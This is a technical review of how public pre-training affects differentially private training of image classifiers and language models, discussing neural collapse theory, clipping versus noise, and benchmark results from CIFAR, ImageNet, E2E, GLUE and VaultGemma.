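*Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the number of features may not matter in linear probing. In neural collapse, which appears late in a classifier's training, the features of each class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up as far apart in direction as possible. With two classes, the points are opposite unit vectors, e and −e.

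Suppose private training of the output layer starts at zero and takes one noisy step. The new weight vector is a multiple of e plus noise in all d directions, where d is now the number of features. The model's score for an example is the dot product of this vector with e or −e, so only the noise along e affects it. The other d − 1 noise components are at right angles to every example, so increasing d doesn't affect the score.

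Real features differ from the ideal point by some shift v. Wang and colleagues define β as the size of the largest entry of v, so v has length at most β√d. The score now includes noise from the other directions, in proportion to the length of v. This extra noise is no larger than the noise along e as long as β ≤ 1/√d. Accordingly, their bound on the probability of a wrong answer contains the term

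exp(−N²ρ/(2(1 + β²d)²)),

where ρ is the privacy parameter of a related definition of differential privacy, with smaller values being stricter. To keep this term constant, N has to grow in proportion to 1 + β²d.

Wang and colleagues measured β on CIFAR-10 for two models pre-trained on ImageNet. The median was about 0.1 for a vision transformer with 768 features and about 0.2 for a ResNet-50, which has weaker features. The threshold for 768 features is 0.036, so even the transformer fails the condition. At β = 0.1, the formula requires 8.7 times as many private examples as perfect features would. Yet the transformer's private accuracy hardly changed when they varied the number of features by sampling or copying them.

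One reason may be that β exaggerates the shifts, because β√d is the length v would have if every entry were as large as the largest. Wang and colleagues scaled the features to length 1 before measuring β. The mean squared distance of such vectors from their class average is 1 minus the squared length of that average, so it can't exceed 1. The typical shift therefore has a length of at most 1, whereas β√d would allow 2.8.

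Small disturbances can break this independence from dimension. When Wang and colleagues added random noise with variance 0.1 to the test features, private accuracy fell sharply as the number of features grew, while the accuracy of ordinary training did not depend on it. In 768 dimensions such noise has a length of almost 9, which is much longer than the features themselves if they again had length 1. An attacker can do more damage with smaller changes by matching the sign of each change to the noise in the corresponding weight. The contributions then add up instead of partly cancelling, which lowers the tolerable β from 1/√d to 1/d, or from 0.036 to 0.0013 for 768 features.

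Adding the same vector to every training feature also makes private learning harder. Take two classes with features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and add (0, 3) to both. At zero weights, this changes the gradients from (−0.5, 0) for both classes to (−0.5, −1.5) for the first and (−0.5, 1.5) for the second. If the classes are equally large, the average is still (−0.5, 0), so ordinary training takes the same step as before. But each gradient is about 3.2 times as long, and private training needs correspondingly more noise to hide it. Class imbalance alone does no harm when the features are perfect, but with the added vector, if 90% of the examples belong to the first class, the average changes to (−0.5, −1.2) and mostly reflects that vector.

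Subtracting the average feature removes the added vector when the classes are balanced. Another remedy is to project the features onto their main directions. For CIFAR-10 with random noise in all features, projecting onto 10 directions worked best, and projecting onto 100 did not help. That test was not fully private because Wang and colleagues computed the directions from the private features without adding noise.

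The theory assumes near-collapse on the private data and does not explain when pre-training produces it. Wang and colleagues expect it mainly when the private classes resemble the public ones. Similarly, in the theory of *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), the loss after private fine-tuning rises as the features useful for the public and private datasets become less alike. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) describes the role of feature learning in private training as largely unexplored.

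### Telling the explanations apart

Low-dimensional gradients, a better basin and near-perfect features all protect against noise. If they explain the gain from pre-training, a randomly initialised model should do almost as well with clipping alone as without it. If clipping bias is the main problem, clipping alone should make that model much worse, but not a pre-trained one. The clipping-only runs of Xiao and colleagues and of Bu and colleagues gave conflicting results. A clear test would be to train the same network from both starting points, with clipping but no noise, until it stops improving.

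Low-dimensional gradients can still point in different directions. The two-example problem has only one weight, so its gradients are one-dimensional, yet clipping still stops training. Identical gradients, however, always lie along one line. Li and colleagues recorded only batch averages, which can't show how much the gradients of individual examples differed. Repeating their projection experiment from random weights would be more informative. If 100 directions were enough there too, and private accuracy were still much lower than after pre-training, the concentration of gradients in a few directions could not explain the gain.

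In Ganesh and colleagues' construction, pre-training helps even though it can raise the gradient variance. Far from S, only d₁ affects the gradients, and τ is at most 1. Once θ₁ enters S, differences in d₂ also affect the gradients, multiplied by a large factor. Researchers could test whether real networks behave like this by saving a model at several points during public pre-training and fine-tuning each copy privately. If accuracy jumped when the hill between the private and non-private models disappeared, while the relative gradient variance changed smoothly, the basin explanation would be the better one.

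Near-perfect features are much harder to separate from low variance. In the two-class problem of Wang and colleagues, each gradient at zero weights is half the length of its feature vector. If the shifts average out, the relative gradient variance equals the root-mean-square length of v. The condition β ≤ 1/√d therefore guarantees a relative gradient variance of at most 1, and adding (0, 3) to the features in the example raises it from 0 to 3. The two explanations differ only in how variance reduces accuracy. With balanced classes, the added vector makes all the gradients equally long at the start, so clipping does not change the direction of their average. If accuracy then fell with noise but not with clipping alone, gradient variance would matter because it weakens the signal relative to the noise, rather than because it causes clipping bias.

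## How much does pre-training help private image classification?

On standard image benchmarks, public pre-training recovers most of the accuracy lost to private training, and it helps most when privacy is strict. Most comparisons change the starting weights and the features together, and often the model too, so they don't show that lower gradient variance causes the improvement.

Most of the figures below come from three studies. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, trained small private classifiers on fixed features. Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, trained private classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification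 through Scale*, showed that large standard networks can work well with DP-SGD. They pre-trained some of their models on JFT-300M or JFT-4B, Google's internal datasets of 300 million and 4 billion labelled images.

| Private data | Model | Public data | ε | Private accuracy | Non-private accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear layer on handcrafted features | none | 3 | 67.0% | 71.1% | Tramèr and Boneh |
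| CIFAR-10 | Linear layer on ResNeXt features | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 80.0% | 84% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear layer on SimCLR features | ImageNet, unlabelled | 2 | 92.7% | 95% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40-4 | none | 8 | 81.4% | over 95% | De and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40-4 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 89.0% | – | De and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40-4 | ImageNet | 8 | 95.6% | – | De and colleagues |
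| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | ImageNet | 8 | 81.8% | – | De and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base | ImageNet, unlabelled | 8 | 84.7% | 88.2% | Bu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | none | 13.2 | 6.9% | 70.8% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Places365 | 10 | 47.9% | – | Kurakin and colleagues |
| ImageNet | NF-ResNet-50 | none | 8 | 32.4% | – | De and colleagues |
| ImageNet | NF-ResNet-50 | JFT-300M | 8 | 75.4% | – | De and colleagues |
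| ImageNet | Large vision transformer | JFT-4B | 1 | 81.1% | – | Mehta and colleagues, quoted by De and colleagues |
| ImageNet | NFNet-F3 | JFT-4B | 1 | 84.4% | 88.5% | De and colleagues |

CIFAR-100 has no row without public data because De and colleagues tested it only with pre-trained models. Most of these results date from 2020 to 2022, so they are not a list of current records. Progress without public data has been slow, at least on ImageNet. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) still gives the 39.2% at ε = 8 that Sander and colleagues published in 2022 as the state of the art for ImageNet without public data.

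Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, but the gains from pre-training are much larger than that. De and colleagues had the resources for only one random seed in their ImageNet runs. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 private training methods and reproduced all the original results, but only 7 methods fully delivered their claimed improvements on other datasets or networks.

### One network, three starting points

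The three Wide-ResNet-40-4 rows are the cleanest comparison because the architecture, private data and ε stay the same. At ε = 8, pre-training on CIFAR-100 adds 7.6 points and pre-training on ImageNet adds 14.2. At ε = 1, accuracy is 56.4% from random initialisation, 80.4% with CIFAR-100 pre-training and 93.6% with ImageNet pre-training, so the gain from ImageNet grows to 37 points. Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowers accuracy by 25 points for the randomly initialised network and by only 2 for the ImageNet-trained one.

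This is partly a ceiling effect, because a model at 95.6% accuracy has little left to gain. But pre-training on ImageNet also divides the error rate by about 4 at ε = 8 and by almost 7 at ε = 1.

Pre-training seems to help mainly by protecting the model against noise. De and colleagues clipped at C = 1 in every run, but for the randomly initialised network, the stricter guarantee raised the noise multiplier σ from 9.4 to 40 and cut the number of updates from 2,000 to 906. If pre-training only reduced clipping bias, it would be hard to explain why the gain more than doubled. Clipping could still play a part, because Rehn and colleagues found that strong noise can make it more harmful. Having fewer updates also favours any model that starts close to a solution.

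The comparison changes only the starting weights, but these determine the features, curvature, basin and gradient variance all at once, so any of the explanations in the previous sections would predict the ranking.

For the larger Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, accuracy depended on how many weights were trained. Linear probing and full fine-tuning started from the same ImageNet features. At ε = 1, linear probing reached 70.3% and full fine-tuning 67.4%. At ε = 8, full fine-tuning did better, reaching 81.8% compared with 77.6% for linear probing. Ke and colleagues also saw full fine-tuning overtake linear probing as the noise weakened.

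### ImageNet and the cost of clipping alone

The ImageNet pairs show bigger gains, but the two runs in each pair differ in more ways. Kurakin and colleagues obtained 6.9% accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for ten passes over the data in batches of 1,024. They reached 47.9% by combining pre-training on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, with other improvements to the training settings, so the 41-point difference isn't due to pre-training alone.

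The two NF-ResNet-50 rows are 43 points apart. The pre-trained run updated only the last layer and used larger images and a smaller batch. De and colleagues found that training only the last layer was just slightly better than fine-tuning the whole pre-trained network, so the smaller number of trained weights can't be the main reason for the gain. Most of it must come from what the network learned on JFT-300M. Larger public datasets and models raised accuracy further, up to 86.7% at ε = 8 with NFNet-F3. That model still reached 77.6% at ε = 0.1. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) finds the same trend across three private datasets.

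Pre-training can help even if the public images aren't photographs. *ViP* (2023) reports 48.9% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8 for a vision transformer pre-trained on synthetic images, almost 10 points above the best result for a model trained from scratch. The two models have different architectures, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the synthetic images alone.

A less prominent experiment by Kurakin and colleagues bears more directly on the variance explanation. They kept the clipping threshold at 1 and reduced the noise to nearly zero, giving an ε of about 10¹⁵, which is far too large to provide meaningful privacy. Each run made ten passes over the training data.

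| Model, trained from scratch | No clipping or noise | Clipping, almost no noise | Clipping and noise, ε = 13.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 56.4% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 58.6% | 5.0% |

Clipping lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and noise lowered it by about 50. Noise therefore caused nearly all of the drop even in networks with random starting weights, where clipping should do the most damage if the variance explanation is right. This agrees with Bu and colleagues' runs on other data, but ten passes are again too few to show the final effect of clipping, because the ordinary ResNet-18 kept improving and reached 70.8% after 90 passes.

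### Better features without public data

Good features can help private training even if they aren't learned from data. Tramèr and Boneh used ScatterNet, a fixed set of filters that respond to edges and textures. At ε = 3, a linear layer on these features reached 67.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best convolutional network in their search reached 59.2% from raw pixels. Without privacy, the convolutional network is more accurate, so the advantage of the handcrafted features is specific to private training.

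The number of weights didn't explain it, because shrinking the convolutional network to about the size of the linear model made little difference. Tramèr and Boneh then compared training with and without noise, clipping the gradients in both cases. At a high learning rate, all the models learned quickly without noise, but adding noise severely impaired training. At a low learning rate, noise had little effect, and the models with handcrafted features learned faster. Private training is limited to a small number of small steps, so it works better with features that allow fast progress.

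Enough private data can replace good features. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 labelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 and found that the convolutional network needed about ten times the original amount of data to overtake ScatterNet. They did not measure gradient variance. More similar gradients and a better-conditioned loss could each explain why good features speed up training.

De and colleagues came closer to changing the gradient variance. Image networks usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. With DP-SGD, using one random copy per image lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the extra variance in the gradients. They then computed gradients for 16 copies of each image and averaged them before clipping. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes one clipped gradient. Averaging different examples, as Xiao and colleagues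 did, required more noise. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.2% without cropped or flipped copies to 78.4%, and training accuracy also rose.

This is probably the best evidence in the image benchmarks that lower gradient variance helps. Averaging over a batch of 4,096 images already removes much of the random variation, so the benefit probably arises during clipping, where a larger share of each gradient's limited length now points in a useful direction. However, averaging over copies of one image removes only the variation between those copies. It leaves the disagreement between different images, which pre-training is supposed to reduce. The model also sees many more versions of each image. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from the technique on the two medical datasets it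 tested.

Together with larger batches and other changes, this averaging raised the Wide-ResNet-40-4's validation accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7% at ε = 8 without any public data. Pre-training on ImageNet would have seemed to add about 45 points instead of 14 if it had been compared with the original 50.8% baseline.

### Making only a tenth of the data public

Bu and colleagues tested how much a small share of public data helps when most of the pre-training is also private. They first trained a ViT-Base publicly on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet using DINO, a method that needs no labels. When progress stalled, they switched to private training on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, with 11 million images in about 11,000 classes. In this stage, they trained a new output layer for 10 passes and then the whole network for 20. Public images made up roughly 10% of the total.

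The finished model classified 41.5% of images correctly on the large private dataset at ε = 8, and 39.8% at ε = 2. The best non-private models reach about 47%. Bu and colleagues then fine-tuned the ε = 8 model without privacy on two other datasets and obtained 55.7% accuracy on Places365 and 60.0% on iNaturalist-2021, a set of plant and animal photographs.

They present these last two results as 9.6 and 21.9 points better than ViP, an earlier privately trained model. But they fine-tuned all the weights of their own model, while the figures for ViP come from linear probing. With linear probing for both, the advantage shrinks to 6.9 and 11.0 points.

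The private stage raised the model's linear-probing accuracy on iNaturalist from 43.5% at its public starting point to 49.1%, but on Places365 only from 52.1% to 53.0%. With 30 labelled images per class from CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 66.9% to 76.4%. So the model learned useful features from the private images, but fine-tuning on the full CIFAR-100 showed that these features were much less useful for another round of private training.

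| Pre-training of the ViT-Base | Fine-tuned without privacy | Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | Fine-tuned at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stage only (DINO) | 88.2% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Public stage, then private stage at ε = 8 | 90.2% | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| Both stages public (MIIL) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 89.2% |

The last two models have the same architecture and differ by only 1.2 points without privacy, but by about 6 points with it. MIIL's training also differed in that it used labels from the start and processed twice as many images. Still, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well a model will tolerate private fine-tuning. The pair is therefore a good candidate for the measurement that is still missing, which is how much per-sample gradients agree on CIFAR-100. If the variance explanation is right, they should agree much more in the fully public model.

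### When a few public images beat the private dataset

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues found in *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision* that the private data sometimes isn't worth using, although all the comparisons so far assume it is. They froze a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained a linear layer on six datasets. They trained one version privately on all the images and another without privacy on only two or five public images per class. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

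| Dataset | All data, no privacy | Few public images only | All data private, ε = 1 | All data private, ε = 3 | AdaMix, ε = 1 | AdaMix, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 12.3% | 40.2% | 95.1% | 81.4% | 39.5% | 36.1% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 32.0% | 64.0% | 96.8% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 10.1% | 16.6% | 33.9% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 25.2% | 43.6% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 40.5% | 33.0% |
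| Oxford Pets | 7.2% | 12.8% | 26.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 14.6% | 24.9% | 60.7% | 27.2% | 23.7% | 20.9% |

At ε = 1, the baseline using the few public images did better on all six datasets, although those images made up less than a tenth of the data. Golatkar and colleagues write that this baseline is always significantly better, but at ε = 3 it was better on only three datasets and slightly worse on the other three.

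Both versions used the same ImageNet features, so these results aren't evidence against pre-training. They show that good general features may not be enough when there are many classes and few private examples of each. CIFAR-10 is a much easier case, with 5,000 training images per class.

AdaMix, the method that Golatkar and colleagues propose, uses the few public images throughout private training:

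1. It trains the linear layer on the public images and starts private training from the result.
2. At each step, it sets the clipping threshold to the 90th percentile of the public gradients' lengths.
3. It projects the clipped private gradients onto the main directions of the public gradient and adds noise only there.
4. It adds the public gradient, which needs neither clipping nor noise, and updates the weights.

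On average over the six datasets, the error rate with ordinary private training was 311% above its non-private level at ε = 1 and 167% above it at ε = 3. AdaMix reduced these increases to 92% and 68%. Using only the public images gave an increase of 102%, so at ε = 1 the private data still contributed very little.

The starting point mattered most. When Golatkar and colleagues removed parts of the method, the public initialisation had the largest effect, followed by the adaptive threshold and then the projection. This isolates the start better than most comparisons do, because the features and the model stay fixed. The problem is also convex, so without privacy the starting point would hardly matter in the end. Their theorem for a simplified version, which also pulls the weights back towards the starting point, explains the difference. The part of the error that comes from privacy is proportional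 to

√d · C · ‖w* − w₀‖ / N,

where w* is the best solution and w₀ the starting point. As in Li and colleagues' bound, a closer start lowers this term even if the examples disagree as much as before. A good start also makes the gradients shorter, which lets AdaMix lower C and thus the noise. Neither effect requires a smaller clipping bias.

CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, can turn class names alone into the initial weights of a classifier. On MIT-67 at ε = 3, private training from these weights did much better than training from zero, though starting from a few public images worked better still. A classifier built only from class names uses no private data, so it has ε = 0. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend reporting its accuracy alongside private results that use unrestricted public data, because a private model can otherwise appear to set a record while doing worse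 than a model that never saw the private images. They recommend CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only as tests of private training from scratch.

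## How much does pre-training help private language models?

Most of the image comparisons lack a matching pair of non-private runs, so they can't separate pre-training's special benefit for private training from its ordinary benefit. One text experiment that can separate them uses the smallest GPT-2 model, with 125 million weights, and E2E, a dataset with about 42,000 short restaurant descriptions for training. The model has to write each description from a table of facts about the restaurant. Ganesh and colleagues compiled the scores below from *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*.

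| GPT-2 on E2E | No privacy | ε = 8 | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on public text | 69.46 | 63.19 | 6.27 |
| Trained from scratch | 65.73 | 24.25 | 41.48 |
| Gain from pre-training | 3.73 | 38.94 | |

All of these figures are in BLEU points. BLEU scores a model's text from 0 to 100 by comparing it with descriptions written by people. It calculates the share of the model's single words that also occur in the human descriptions, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score of texts that are too short. A text with the right words in the wrong order scores badly because few of its longer runs match.

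Pre-training adds about ten times as many BLEU points with privacy as without it. The ratio is also about ten on ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, so the result isn't specific to BLEU. At ε = 3, the gain in BLEU rises to 46 points, because the model trained from scratch falls to 15.5 while the pre-trained one still reaches 61.5. The difference between the gains with and without privacy was one reason Ganesh and colleagues proposed the basin explanation.

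But the run from scratch may have had poor settings. The paper lists the settings searched for each fine-tuning method but none for training from scratch. The run's privacy accounting matches that of full fine-tuning, which suggests it used the same number of passes over the data and a batch of at most 1,024 examples. Private training from scratch tends to need much larger batches.

### Early attempts

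In *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020) had tried the same idea on a much smaller scale. They pre-trained simple networks with three hidden layers on the Brown corpus, a collection of general English text, and fine-tuned them on 10,000 Reddit comments. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words.

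Before fine-tuning, their smaller network had a perplexity of 1,585 on Reddit. Fine-tuning lowered this to 1,038 without privacy and to 1,473 at ε = 9.75. Private training on the Reddit comments alone produced only useless models.

Private fine-tuning therefore achieved about a fifth of the non-private improvement. Noise doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, because perplexity stayed at 1,481 when the noise multiplier was cut from 1.1 to 0.1. Clipping was the same in both runs and could have limited the improvement, either by biasing the gradients or by making the steps too short. Noise clearly mattered for a larger network, whose perplexity became infinite at the higher noise level but not at the lower one. All of these models were poor by later standards. GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 45 on the Reddit data when Kerrigan and colleagues fine-tuned it without privacy.

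### Large batches and the signal in the gradients

The 2021 experiments with GPT-2 worked much better, partly because of the model and partly because of the training settings. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* shows that the small batches and low learning rates normally used in non-private fine-tuning hurt private training. On E2E at ε = 3, the best scores, around 62 BLEU, required both a large batch and a high learning rate, while badly chosen settings could leave a pre-trained model little better than one with random weights.

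The signal-to-noise ratio associated with better final models is the length of the average clipped gradient divided by the length of the noise, averaged over the first 30 updates. It grows with the batch size, but even successful runs can have a low ratio. The average clipped gradient is at most C long, and the noise is about σC√d/B long. With 125 million weights, a batch of 1,024 and σ = 1, the noise is about 11 times the maximum length of the average clipped gradient.

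This ratio comes close to measuring how similar the directions of the examples' gradients are, which the variance explanation depends on. The researchers got the best results with a clipping threshold so small that it shortened almost every gradient. After such clipping, the average gradient is longer when the directions are more similar, and the length of the noise is known. Comparing the ratio for GPT-2 with pre-trained and with random weights, at the same batch size and noise level, would therefore show whether pre-training makes the directions more similar.

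Such a small threshold may work because gradients agree well enough after pre-training for clipping to do little harm, or because clipping is fairly harmless for transformers in general. In runs by Bu and colleagues, for example, clipping barely slowed the training of a GPT-2 model from scratch on Python code. Running the four-way E2E comparison with clipping but no noise would help to decide between these explanations.

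### Training all the weights or only a few

In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) expected the noise to do less harm if they trained fewer weights. Their most successful method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W and learns a correction LR, the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 16, L and R have about 25,000 entries together, compared with 590,000 in W. The correction starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pre-trained model.

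They tested it on the film-review task SST-2 and three other tasks from GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests:

- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?
- QQP: do two questions mean the same thing?
- MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or do neither?

At ε = 6.7, RoBERTa-large averaged 90.3% with LoRA, compared with 93.4% for non-private full fine-tuning. The smaller RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2%, compared with 91.8%. The larger model lost less from private training, even though it has more weights. GPT-2 models showed the same trend on DART, a harder dataset of table descriptions, where the loss fell from 5.1 BLEU points for a medium-sized model to 4.3 for the largest. Larger models also tend to learn better features in pre-training, so size alone may not be the cause.

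Private full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base averaged only 68.5% in the same experiments. That low figure was mostly an artefact, so it is weak evidence that adding noise to every weight severely harms accuracy. The other 2021 group fully fine-tuned the same model and averaged 85.0%, or 87.3% with a better task format, at an ε of about 7 by Yu and colleagues' accounting method. Yu and colleagues then added a note to their paper attributing their low figure to poor settings and insufficient numerical precision.

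The E2E results give a fuller picture of how much the number of trained weights matters:

| GPT-2 on E2E | What is trained | BLEU, ε = 8 | ROUGE-L, ε = 8 | ROUGE-L, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125 million weights | 63.2 | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| LoRA | about 0.15 million new weights | 63.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Prefix-tuning | about 10 million new weights | 49.3 | 60.7 | 70.8 |
| Top layers only | 2 of 12 transformer blocks | 26.9 | 46.4 | 68.7 |
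| From scratch | 125 million weights | 24.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |

Full fine-tuning adds noise to about 830 times as many weights as LoRA does, which makes the noise vector about 29 times as long. Yet the two methods perform equally well at ε = 8, and full fine-tuning is 3.4 BLEU points ahead at ε = 3. Yu and colleagues called this an intriguing theoretical question. One possible answer is that the gradients are low-dimensional, which would make most of the noise harmless.

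Surprisingly, training only the top two blocks under privacy does hardly better than training from scratch, even though it keeps the pre-trained weights everywhere else and adds noise to far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. Performance therefore depends on which weights the developer trains as well as on a good starting point, perhaps because the top blocks can adapt to the task only through many precise steps, which privacy doesn't allow. Gradient variance could also differ between these methods, since each trains a different set of weights and so has its own τ, but nobody recorded it.

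### Making the private task look like pre-training

As mentioned earlier, turning SST-2 into a fill-in-the-gap exercise like the one used in pre-training improved private accuracy by 3–5 points. The model reads the review followed by "It is" and a gap, and chooses between "awesome" and "terrible". The benefit varies between tasks, though. These are the results for RoBERTa-base at ε = 8, with full fine-tuning in both cases:

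| Task | Training examples | New output layer | Filling a gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | over 60,000 | 85.9% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
| QNLI | over 100,000 | 84.8% | 87.9% | 3.1 |
| QQP | under 400,000 | 86.2% | 86.1% | −0.1 |
| MNLI | under 400,000 | 83.3% | 83.2% | −0.1 |

The format helped only on the two smaller datasets. The researchers also made more passes over the larger datasets, which gave a new output layer much more time to recover from its bad start.

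A further test on SST-2 kept the network, data and format the same and changed only the two words that stand for the classes. Before any fine-tuning, the model classifies reviews better with some pairs of words than with others. Starting with a better pair raised the accuracy of private fine-tuning by 1–2 points, but made no significant difference without privacy. The test comes close to isolating the effect of smaller initial errors. By the output-layer formula, smaller errors mean lower gradient variance, but they also leave the model with less to learn, which helps whenever the number of useful steps is limited.

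### What private training from scratch can reach

The collapse to 24 BLEU happened with 42,000 examples and modest batches. Language models can learn privately from scratch with more data and larger batches, as Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, did. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes private training on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares the model's benchmark scores with those of two models that Google and OpenAI trained without privacy.

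| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team describes private training as comparable to non-private training from roughly five years earlier. The gap is largest in general knowledge and smallest in social situations.

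VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. By the formula above, the length of the noise in each update was only about 4% of the clipping threshold, compared with about 11 times the threshold in the GPT-2 example. So with enough data and computation, a developer can get a good signal-to-noise ratio without public pre-training. The 100,000 updates processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the data. VaultGemma still performs far worse than Gemma 3, but we can't tell from this comparison whether clipping or noise is responsible, because Gemma 3 was trained without either. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer design.

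### Recent fine-tuning methods

Dadsetan and Rudzicz describe private performance on GLUE, a standard fine-tuning benchmark, as largely saturated and aim to reach the same accuracy with less computation. *FIBER* (2026) compares two methods that filter noise out of private gradients. The methods differ less when fine-tuning RoBERTa with LoRA than when training image models from scratch, and one suggested reason is that good pre-trained features leave less to gain from removing noise. This fits the view that pre-training makes noise less harmful.

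Private models can still lag despite this saturation, especially when data is scarce. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only 1,024 private records per task. With RoBERTa-large and ε = 1, full fine-tuning reached 93.0% on SST-2 but only 76.3% on MNLI, where Yu and colleagues had reached 87.8% with the full dataset at ε = 6.7. The pre-trained model can almost judge the sentiment of a review already, but it has to learn more from the private records for MNLI.

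Sha and colleagues' method chooses which layers to train. It uses a small part of the privacy budget to create synthetic examples, tries out sets of layers on them, and keeps the set that works best under the most damaging disturbance of a given size. This raised accuracy on MNLI to 77.0%. Choosing layers by their accuracy without any disturbance gave only 67.0%, much worse than training everything. The best layers for private training therefore differ from the best ones for ordinary training.

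*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to nearly close the accuracy gap between private and non-private fine-tuning. The method first fine-tunes the model briefly and extracts the main directions in which the weights moved. It then restricts private training to 32 or 64 of these directions and adds noise only there. At ε = 4, RoBERTa-base reached 86.8% on MNLI, compared with 87.8% without privacy.

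But the method depends on finding the directions without noise. When Zheng and colleagues found them privately, using ε = 3 for that stage and ε = 1 for the rest, accuracy on MNLI fell to 35.8%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Taking the directions from a different, public dataset avoids this loss of accuracy. With directions from IMDB, another collection of film reviews, the model reached 90.1% on SST-2, but full fine-tuning did at least as well in 2021 without a second dataset. Zheng and colleagues' comparison with ordinary DP-SGD is also unfair. Their baseline scored 33.5% on MNLI with a batch size of 32, while the 2021 experiments scored over 82% with larger batches, even at ε = 3.

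### New facts are harder to learn than style

BLEU and classification accuracy can miss factual errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) tested whether privately tuned models get their facts right. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that were created after the model's pre-training data ended. The model then wrote articles from their titles, and FactScore, an automatic method, split each text into individual claims and checked them against the original article.

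| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims by 4 to 5 points, and private fine-tuning by at most 1.5. On the AI articles, most of which covered subjects the model could not have known, the private models hardly improved. Human raters saw a similar difference in the higher-scoring AI articles, where they found support in the source for 54% of the claims from the non-private model and 32% of those from the model tuned at ε = 16. On science topics, the private model often had lower perplexity than the non-private one despite making more errors, so perplexity did not reveal the problem.

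Private fine-tuning made GPT-J worse at learning new facts but did not significantly damage what it already knew. VaultGemma, which was trained privately throughout, had a similar weakness. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for the largest GPT-2, which was released before those articles existed.

Ramesh and colleagues also taught the small GPT-2 model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, the pre-trained model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and the model with random weights learned none. At ε = 13 and below, neither model learned any. The test had only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. Pre-training clearly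 helped at ε = 30, but not enough for the model to learn the less frequent facts.

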